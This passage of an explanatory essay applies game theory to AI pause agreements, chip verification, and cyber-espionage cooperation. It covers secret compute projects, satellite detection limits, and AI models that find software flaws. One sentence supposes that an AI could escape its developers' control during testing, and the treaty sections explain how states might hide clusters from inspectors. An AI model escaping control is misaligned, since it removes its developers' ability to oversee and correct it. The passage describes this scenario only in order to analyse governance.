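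The last column assumes that the cheat still has a 60 per cent chance of winning every round after its rival finds out, which raises the threshold for p^k to 0.75. A larger prize also shortens the longest tolerable delay. If the chance of AGI were 1 per cent per round and finishing first were worth 100 instead of 10, that delay would fall from 97 rounds to 5. The middle column is therefore optimistic for a technology that gives its owner a large and lasting advantage, especially since a longer secret project would usually build a longer lead.

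### Seeing that a rival has stopped

In this calculation, faster detection can only help. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, reaches a more complicated result for firms that must detect whether a rival has stopped racing. Each firm in the model develops its technology at the same speed until it stops for good, and the risk of disaster lasts until both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point in any equilibrium. At that point, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too than accept more danger for more profit, so the first to stop can count on the other to follow.

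If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, the firm that has stopped loses profit to its rival and remains in danger until the rival notices. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the delay is long enough. But in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where a race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 units. Slow news is therefore a fairly small problem in that example if each firm knows that the other is rational.

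Delay is a bigger problem if each firm fears that the other will never stop. With an average delay of two units, the example's formulas put the boundary between low and moderate trust at about a 9 per cent chance that the other firm is rational, and the boundary between moderate and high trust at about 17 per cent. Disaster is certain only in the low-trust range.

Both boundaries shift with the speed of detection, but faster detection does not always help. The firms could both stop at an agreed moment, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes stopping together harder to sustain, because each firm is tempted to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting if it finds out sooner. The table shows the effect on two firms that each put the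 chance that the other is rational at about 8 per cent.

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units | Rational firms stop at once, or both firms race to disaster |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 units | Both firms always race to disaster |
| Less than 0.56 units | Stopping first can be worthwhile, so disaster is no longer certain |

Governments negotiating a pause could face the same difficulty. Moderately good inspection might encourage each to insist that the other stop first, and only very quick inspection would make stopping first safe. Stopping first is probably less risky for governments than for the firms in the model, because a government that saw its rival still racing could start again, and the firms cannot.

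*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, examines when two firms would keep pace with safety research if they can resume development. In one version, each firm's newest models stay internal for a fixed period, during which its rival cannot see them. The length of this period matters only when the danger lies between the paper's two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, the firms do not keep pace however short the period is, and above the upper cutoff, they can do so however long it is. With the numbers of the earlier example and a constant risk of 0.9 above the safety threshold, the firms can keep pace only if they hide their models for no more than about 0.61 units of time, a little over half the average time to a disaster once released models have passed the threshold. This version assumes that a hidden model poses no danger until its release, which is doubtful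 for AI that could escape its developers' control during testing.

### A response window that shrinks

A delay in detecting a breach may be short enough when an agreement begins but too long later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Before the pause, the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the follower starts a secret project when the pause begins, it has less left to learn from the leader as it closes the gap, so it would need 12 months to catch up rather than six.

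However, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret project started two years into the pause would have far more of it and would catch up in 5.74 months, even though the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

Gan combines this with a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 3.2, R is 2.5, P is 1 and S is 0.6. A follower that cheats gets T if it catches up before the leader finds out. If the leader finds out in time, it ends the pause, both countries race, and the cheat gets P. If q is the chance that the leader finds out in time, cheating does not pay as long as

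q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

or q ≥ 0.32. Monitoring can therefore miss two secret projects in three and still deter them. But as the window shrinks, the countries have to monitor more intensively to keep that chance at 32 per cent, and their costs rise in proportion.

| Month of the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Value of the agreement to each country after paying for monitoring |
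|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 |

Each country gets a payoff of 1 from a race, so after month 18.9 both would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The date changes a lot under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
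| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs one month to respond after finding a breach | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. With cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying at the date of 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. In the last row, the rivals are nearly level, and the follower would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. That is too short for an agreement at the main example's monitoring cost, but an agreement could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

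These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results are sensitive to these choices. In the main example, a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. If Gan uses the scenario's figure of 80 per cent instead, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to do so is not credible. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4.

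Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the same simulation, however, a follower that cheated undetected for all 36 months would overtake the paused leader but still finish second, because the leader would have far more research capacity when it resumed. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a country could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

Even where the threat deters cheating, it does not protect a country from a rival that cheats anyway. With just enough monitoring to do this, a secret project would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that feared permanent defeat might insist on that protection and so reject an agreement that is workable in the model.

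The main argument is sounder than the dates. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, a breach becomes quicker to carry out, so inspectors have to find it sooner. Governments could inspect more often as the pause goes on, or limit the growth of computing power as well as its use. Limiting growth would address the cause but would cost the chip industry much more.

### What inspectors and satellites can find

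Governments would try to verify an AI agreement mainly by keeping track of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for doing this and divides the work into checking the chips that states have declared, tracking newly made ones, and finding ones they have hidden.

Declared chips are the easiest to check because inspectors can visit them, count them, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure a data centre's power use and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun part of a training run, the process that produces a model, to see whether it gives the result its developer declared. Some proposed tools are unfinished, including devices built into chips to report how their owners use them. But if inspectors cannot tell what a facility is doing, they can have its power cut off, and Koopmanschap and Barten think this last resort makes the task feasible.

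New chips are also fairly easy to track, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three firms supply the specialised memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, although thieves or smugglers might divert small numbers.

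Finding chips that a state has hidden is the hardest task. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. Epoch concentrated on large facilities and used public sources, so a determined search would find more. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, on the order of a million chips would have no known owner.

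How easily outsiders can find a data centre depends on its size, which analysts often measure in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia AI chip.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | Signs visible from outside | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on an unusually small building | Good |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much lower |
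| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the chips fit in a 12-metre container | Very low |

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. It found every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four cases are too few to establish a lower limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. However, the figure applies to facilities that nobody has tried to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding the larger one would be difficult.

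Electricity records are of limited help. Many crypto mines, smelters and chemical plants also draw 10 MW day and night, and a foreign government would need the local utility's cooperation to see the records. For smaller sites, inspectors would depend more on whistleblowers, interviews, sales records and spies, but small sites employ fewer people who might talk. Inspectors who find an undeclared data centre can usually tell which state is responsible from its location, whereas investigators of a cyber operation must also establish who carried it out.

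### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

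The draft limits training by the number of calculations a training run uses, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
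| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Before a monitored run, the developer would have to show officials all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both be at the site, and either could refuse permission. The run could use only methods from an approved list. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, and governments would police this restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think such policing is possible because at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

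The rule would let anyone own up to 16 chips without monitoring, but satellites can reliably find only clusters of about 10,000 or more. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, a hidden cluster of 10,000 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. A cluster of 1,000 would need 23 days, one of 100 nearly eight months, and one of 16 four years. The 16-chip rule would therefore work well if states obeyed it, but satellites could not enforce it, so inspectors would have to rely on chip tracking and informers.

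A run of 10^24 FLOP would not by itself produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set their limit cautiously, below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Two 2025 proposals, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, would ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than six years to complete a run that large, so inspectors would have far longer to find it.

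That margin would not last if algorithms kept improving. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, the hidden cluster could do in about three months what would once have taken it six years. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as chips, although research is much harder to observe than a data centre.

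The draft treaty also has to leave time for a response, which could range from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting a project. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas one that still had its data centres could move quickly. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on inspection and a firm response to make up for the shorter warning. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

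### When transparency is itself a danger

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Gan cites, argues that the transparency needed to show compliance can also threaten a state's security. On this view, two governments may both prefer mutual restraint and have inspectors who could verify it, yet reject an agreement because of what the inspectors would learn.

AI inspection would reveal sensitive information, including where a country's data centres are and how it trains its models. A rival could use the locations to plan sabotage or an attack. Concentrating chips in a few monitored facilities would simplify inspection, but it would also give an attacker fewer targets to hit. A Chinese inspector who had to approve American training code would have to read it, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their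 plan.

Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the danger of exposing secrets, but its figures give a rough sense of how much that danger could matter. At the start of the pause, cooperation fails if monitoring takes more than about 1.74 times the resources assumed in the main example. If countries considered the exposure of their secrets a loss equal to three-quarters of those resources, the total would pass that limit and they could not reach an agreement. Leaks would also shorten the response window, because the follower catches up partly by learning from the leader. In the model, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and faster spreading would shorten it.

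Several proposed remedies would limit what inspectors learn. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could examine data only under supervision, with a log of what they looked at, and could not take data or storage devices away. This would prevent wholesale copying, but an expert could still remember a useful idea. The coalition's technical staff could also demand copies of a model during and after training, which would make the coalition's computers a target for spies.

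Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that developers could prove what they had trained without handing over the model or the data. A developer would keep records that let an inspector check that a training run followed the declared procedure. Koopmanschap and Barten list such proofs among the methods that could reduce the need for intrusive inspection, but implementation details remain unsettled. A proof for a declared run would also not reveal chips that a state has hidden.

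Other methods would monitor the hardware. Instruments outside the chips could measure power and network traffic. This would reveal less than reading the code but leave more doubt about what the chips are doing. Devices inside the chips could report forbidden uses automatically, so fewer foreign inspectors would have to be present. But each government would have to trust the devices, and Chinese officials might reasonably hesitate to rely on ones that American companies designed.

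These remedies protect code and data better than they conceal where the chips are. Inspectors must know where a data centre is to confirm that it is following the rules, so each country would have to give its rival a list of its most important AI facilities. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction might welcome this, but a government that expected its rival to defect would not. Scher and colleagues propose starting with modest transparency measures and adding stricter ones later, which would let governments see how a rival used the first information before they disclosed more. Chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime.

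## Cooperation and defection in cyberspace

Governments have broken into each other's computers for decades, so there is a long record of how states behave in cyberspace when breaches are hard to prove. Unlike in the race to AGI, states defect all the time and can usually deny it. The victim nearly always survives and can respond, which by Jervis's reasoning should make cooperation less risky. But there are many players, including criminals, and a victim may not know which of them to punish. The main weapon is a secret software flaw, and a state that keeps one secret leaves the same flaw in its own networks.

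### Keeping or disclosing a software flaw

Suppose two rival states use the same software and each discovers a different flaw in it. Each can disclose its flaw, so that the maker repairs it, or keep it for spying. A kept flaw is worth v to the state that uses it and harms the rival by h. With probability r, criminals or a third state also find the kept flaw and harm each of the two states by d, since both run the software.

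| Payoff | Formula | Main example | Flaw easier to rediscover | Espionage worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (keep alone) | v − rd | 3 | −1 | 9 |
| R (both disclose) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P (both keep) | v − h − 2rd | −4 | −12 | 2 |
| S (disclose alone) | −h − rd | −7 | −11 | −7 |
| Game | | Prisoner's dilemma | No dilemma: both disclose | Deadlock |

In the main example, v is 4, h is 6, d is 20 and r is 5 per cent. The fourth column raises r to 25 per cent, and the last raises v to 10. These numbers are only illustrative. A state does better by keeping a flaw, whatever its rival does, when v is greater than rd. Both states would still prefer mutual disclosure if v is less than h + 2rd. If v is greater than that, they would rather keep spying on each other, so they have no reason to negotiate disclosure.

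With these values of v and d, a state should disclose once r exceeds 20 per cent. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, cite evidence that over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris later estimated, from a larger set of flaws, that 15 to 20 per cent were found at least twice within a year. The game is a prisoner's dilemma at the first rate, and the second is close to the threshold for disclosure.

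The threshold also depends on how much a country has to lose. If d were 100 for one state because its economy relied more heavily on the software, it would disclose even while its rival kept its own flaws, since its loss would be 11 instead of 12. This may be one reason the United States discloses so much. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies abroad and protects American government networks, said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure does not show how valuable the other 9 per cent were, and the WannaCry worm later used a flaw that the agency had kept. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, which can let its agencies see them before anyone has repaired them.

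In principle, repeated dealings could sustain disclosure. Suppose each state finds a new flaw in every round, has a δ of 0.9 and uses the grim trigger. In the main example, a cheat gains 3 per round until its rival catches it and loses 4 per round afterwards. If the chance of detection in each round is m, cheating does not pay as long as

3 ≤ 4δm/(1 − δ),

or m ≥ 0.083. A one-in-twelve chance of detection would be enough. But a state that finds a flaw in use has to work out who was using it, and the culprit can claim to have discovered it the day before. Nobody can inspect a stockpile of flaws, which might fit on a memory stick, so the threat to stop disclosing has little to act on.

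### When a state uses what it has kept

A state that keeps a flaw must also choose when to use it, because using it may reveal it. Axelrod and Iliev describe a flaw, or any other means of entry, with two probabilities. Persistence, p, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state does not use it now. Stealth, s, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state does use it now. The state knows the current stakes but not future ones, so it sets a threshold and waits until the stakes reach it.

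Let f be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and δ the weight of next year's gains, as in the repeated game. The flaw is then worth

V = fG/(1 − δp + fδ(p − s)).

In Axelrod and Iliev's example of this, the roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year, δ is 0.9, and using the flaw halves its chance of surviving the year.

| Persistence | Best threshold | Value of the flaw |
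|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 (use it at once) | 3.66 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.52 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 7.69 |

A state has more reason to wait if the flaw it holds is likely to last. If the flaw is stealthy, the state has less reason to hold back, because it can probably use the flaw again. Waiting also makes more sense when very large stakes are possible but rare. If the six possible stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a state with a perfectly persistent flaw would wait for one of the top two instead of one of the top three. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence that a rival lacks the means to attack, since the rival may be waiting for a war.

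Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, the worm that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and that reporters have traced to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet had low persistence because it relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which someone might have repaired, but it had high stealth, going undetected for 17 months. Under the model, its makers should have used it as soon as possible, and they apparently did. In a University of Kent blog post, a computer scientist objected that users of the model have to guess its probabilities and measure effects that nobody can measure. This is a fair criticism of using the model to guide military decisions, but its main comparisons do not depend on exact values.

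Persistence falls when more people hunt for flaws, and AI could have the same effect by making flaws easier to find. In the disclosure game, lower persistence makes secrecy less attractive. In the timing model, it also lowers the threshold for attack, so a state that already has a stockpile has reason to use it sooner. Better flaw-finding could therefore lead to more disclosure in the long run but more attacks before then.

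### Attribution and blame

A victim that knows who attacked it may still prefer not to blame the attacker publicly. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this as a blame game between an attacker and a victim. Some attackers are vulnerable, meaning public blame would hurt them, perhaps because the victim can strike back or because exposure would damage their standing. Blame would not hurt other attackers, and a victim may or may not know which kind it faces.

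An uncertain victim weighs the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker (g), the cost of blaming an invulnerable one (C) and the cost of staying silent (n). It should assign blame if it thinks the chance that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(C − n)/(g + C).

If g is 3, C is 5 and n, the cost of silence, is 1, the chance must exceed 50 per cent. If public anger raises n to 3, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. Edwards and colleagues see this pressure in Washington's decision to blame Russia for the 2016 theft of Democratic Party emails, although President Obama doubted that shaming would influence Moscow. Washington was more restrained when Chinese hackers took the personal records of 21.5 million people from a federal personnel agency.

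In this model, peace between two states is stable only if both are vulnerable. An invulnerable attacker always attacks, and a victim that knows this will tolerate the attack if blaming the attacker would hurt it more than staying silent. A third party can also break the peace by staging an attack that one state blames on the other.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own ability to attribute attacks, but their conditions contain an important exception. If a vulnerable attacker would lose more from blame than it would gain from the attack, it holds back when it knows that the victim is confident enough to assign blame, but it may attack a less confident victim. Better attribution can therefore deter such an attacker, but only if the attacker knows about the improvement. This is difficult to arrange because governments usually hide how they trace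 intruders.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) considers a defender who faces several possible attackers and can miss an attack, see one that did not happen, or identify the wrong attacker. In 1998 the Pentagon traced intrusions into its computers to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

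The defender wants to punish only the guilty, so it considers how often each suspect attacks. Suppose it detects an attack and has no other clue about which of two equally aggressive states is responsible. Each has a 50 per cent probability of being the attacker. If one becomes three times as aggressive as the other, the probability for the less aggressive state falls to 25 per cent, and that state can attack with less fear of retaliation. One state's aggression thus encourages others to attack. Some attackers exploit this. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, knowing that North Korea was already a likely suspect.

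Baliga and colleagues show that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, but that some other improvements in attribution weaken it, including those that come from seeking too much certainty. For example, a defender might retaliate whenever it is at least 75 per cent sure that a suspect is guilty, and its evidence might usually leave it 80 per cent sure. It then adopts a test that leaves it 95 per cent sure in four cases out of seven and 60 per cent sure in the other three. Although the test is informative, a guilty attacker who never escaped retaliation before now escapes about a third of the time. The defender could avoid this by committing in advance to respond on the evidence it already has.

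The practical advice is to concentrate on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. Wolitzky told MIT News that imperfect attribution "makes deterrence multilateral". It also makes it hard for two states to enforce a cyber agreement by tit for tat, because either may retaliate for something a third state did.

Governments could try to deter attacks by advertising their capabilities. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that vague signals can sometimes work. They are limited because a government that proved it could enter a rival's network would also show the rival what to repair, a drawback that missile tests do not have.

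### Mutual fear or tacit restraint

Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) applied Jervis's security dilemma to hacking. A state that wants to attack a network in a crisis has to get inside beforehand, because finding a way in and learning how the network works can take months. A state that only wants to defend itself also has a reason to break in, since the best way to learn what foreign hackers are planning is often to watch them from inside their own systems. A victim who finds an intruder sees the same thing in both cases, so even a purely defensive intrusion may frighten the victim into responding.

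Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett describe a more stable arrangement, which they call agreed competition. In their account, states have come to accept continuous hacking below the level of armed attack. States steal, probe and disrupt, but they avoid destruction severe enough to justify a military response, and they learn the limits by observing one another. On this view, intrusions seldom cause panic because governments expect them.

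The public record so far fits agreed competition better. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states engaged in cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011, and that most of their cyber operations were limited. Such counts omit undetected operations, but destructive ones are hard to hide. No cyber operation has by itself started a war between major powers.

But states may be holding back only because the stakes have been low, as the timing model would predict. In February 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of power, water and transport companies, apparently to disrupt them in a future conflict, since they held little worth stealing. Buchanan worried about this kind of intrusion, and years of calm do not show how two governments would interpret it during a confrontation over Taiwan. Tacit limits are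 also hard to enforce because the two sides have never agreed on where they are.

### The 2015 agreement between the United States and China

The best test of an explicit limit is the agreement on commercial cyber theft that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. In February 2013, the security company Mandiant had traced thefts from 141 organisations to a unit of the Chinese army. The United States indicted five of the unit's officers in May 2014, and China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. In April 2015, Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions over hacking, and by late summer officials were telling reporters that he might use it before Xi's state visit. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

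The United States and China agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets and other business information to give their companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help in investigating cybercrime, set up a regular dialogue between ministers and planned a hotline. The agreement did not restrict espionage conducted for national security. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, had admitted that the United States would have taken the federal personnel records if it had been in China's place. The agreement had no inspectors, so the United States relied on its intelligence agencies and private security companies to detect violations.

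One of those companies, FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, published the best-known measurements in June 2016. It had tracked 72 groups that it believed to be based in China. The number of network break-ins it detected by these groups fell from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016, but the decline began in mid-2014, about a year before the agreement. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempted break-ins at American technology and pharmaceutical firms beginning the day after the announcement.

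Several other developments could explain much of the fall. The indictments and Mandiant's report had already exposed the army's hackers. Xi's campaign against corruption would have discouraged officers from stealing secrets to order for private clients. He was also reorganising the army and bringing its cyber forces under a new command. Some of the work moved to the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service with more careful hackers, so the fall FireEye observed may partly reflect intrusions it could not detect. FireEye attributed the change to Chinese reforms, public exposure and American pressure.

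The agreement is therefore weak evidence that a promise changed China's behaviour, but better evidence that pressure did. In the terms of the blame game, the United States had made China vulnerable by using publicity, indictments and the threat of sanctions to make being blamed more damaging. China gave up something its leaders may already have found inconvenient, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call the agreement fairly shallow.

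The restraint did not last. In 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to steal commercial secrets, and that December US prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer networks. According to the indictment, the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said the campaign broke the 2015 promise. By then the two countries were in a trade war. A government that already faces tariffs has less to lose from the threat of economic punishment, so the dispute probably weakened the incentive behind the agreement. But the trade war cannot fully explain the hacking, since the same hackers had been active before it began. The delay between the offences and the charges also shows how slow the response can be when a victim has to build a legal case first.

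### Crime control and espionage

States have cooperated more successfully in fighting cybercrime than in limiting espionage against each other. Nearly every government wants to protect its banks and hospitals from fraud and extortion, and it gives up little by helping another state catch the criminals. But most large states value what they learn from espionage more than they fear what they lose to it, which is the deadlock in the last column of the disclosure game.

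The main treaty on computer crime is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. Its members must criminalize acts such as illegal access and computer fraud, preserve electronic evidence at each other's request and maintain a 24-hour contact point. About 80 states have joined, including the United States and Japan, but Russia and China have not. Russia objects especially to a clause that lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking its government, if someone entitled to disclose the data consents.

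Russia proposed a United Nations treaty, and the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. About 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. China, Russia, Britain and the European Union signed, but the United States did not. Signing alone does not oblige anyone to carry out the convention, which enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

Human rights groups and technology companies both opposed the treaty. It lets governments collect and share electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime involved no hacking. Critics fear that authoritarian states will use this power to pursue journalists and dissidents abroad, and that prosecutors will charge researchers who look for security flaws to get them fixed. Supporters reply that a state can refuse a request if it thinks the purpose is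 political persecution. Still, the dispute shows that governments may all oppose cybercrime but disagree about whom to treat as criminals.

The UN's norms for state behaviour developed separately. After the experts' 2015 report and failed talks in 2017, Russia and the United States sponsored rival negotiating groups, both of which reaffirmed the norms in 2021. In July 2025 the members of a later group, open to every UN member, agreed to replace it with a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. States have also set up a directory of officials to call during a cyber incident. Such contact between officials is the kind of progress Keohane described. But the norms remain voluntary, and no body decides whether a state has broken them. Governments have all endorsed the norm against attacking infrastructure, but they still accuse one another of such attacks.

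Ransomware, which criminals use to lock victims' files until the victims pay, has produced the most practical cooperation. The United States launched the International Counter Ransomware Initiative in 2021 with about 30 partners, and it had 68 members by 2024. In February 2024, police from ten countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. LockBit had new sites running within days but never fully recovered its position. The analysis company Chainalysis estimates that ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, though better backups and victims' refusal to pay also contributed.

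Even cooperation against cybercrime depends on relations between governments. Many ransomware groups work from Russia, where the authorities have generally left them alone if they attack only foreigners. In January 2022, Russia arrested members of the REvil group at the request of the United States. It invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the two governments' channel on cybercrime soon closed. A state that shelters criminals can use them against its rivals and deny responsibility, so its willingness to control crime depends partly on its interest in espionage and sabotage.

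### Mythos and Project Glasswing

AI has made software flaws much faster to find and exploit. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before others could exploit them. In "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), Epoch AI judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

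Glasswing amounts to large-scale disclosure. It shrinks every stockpile of flaws, including the American government's, and its repairs protect anyone who installs them. The restriction also gave governments an opportunity to coordinate, because a company that wanted to repair flaws briefly had a tool that most attackers lacked. Governments could have used that time to agree on who should receive such tools early, how to warn foreign operators of power grids and hospitals, and which targets to leave alone. They shared a reason to do so, since they all expected comparable models to spread.

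Soon afterwards, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards. European governments had been outside the programme's inner circle that spring, and in July the European Commission proposed its own plan, which Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) connected with Europe's reliance on American systems. Relations with China had not improved by the autumn. After Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that China was highly likely to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman rejected the claim. According to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), she also called AI's cyber risks a common challenge that needed new rules under the United Nations. Both governments accepted that the danger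 was shared, but each blamed the other's conduct.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies will finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

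Governments and the public learned of the discovery at different times and in different detail.

| Who | What they learned |
|---|---|
| American government | The weaknesses themselves, from the companies |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | That the discovery was new and valid, through classified channels |
| Governments in the European Union | Little reliable information when the first reports appeared |
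| The public | A warning on 2 December and the companies' statement three days later |

Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer confirmed the discovery but referred questions about its secrecy to the NSA. The European Union is in a weaker position. Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Politico report, describes officials trying to compare risks and calm the public without enough information. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel complained that Europeans would get the most important facts late. No public account mentions a warning to China beyond what everyone received.

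There are good reasons for the secrecy. A developer can fix an ordinary flaw with an update, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every system that uses it, and organisations may need years to replace those systems. Publishing the details now would help attackers before most defenders had replaced theirs. The announcement was still cooperative in one respect, because any country can act on the warning without the details by adopting post-quantum cryptography. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that eight technology companies backed the NSA's call to speed up the change.

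However, the same secrecy gives the United States the option to defect. The NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and it now knows about weaknesses that most other governments cannot examine. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that the companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power. There is no public evidence that the United States is using the weaknesses to spy. But a government doing so would withhold the same details and give the same reasons, so outsiders cannot tell responsible disclosure from the start of an intelligence advantage.

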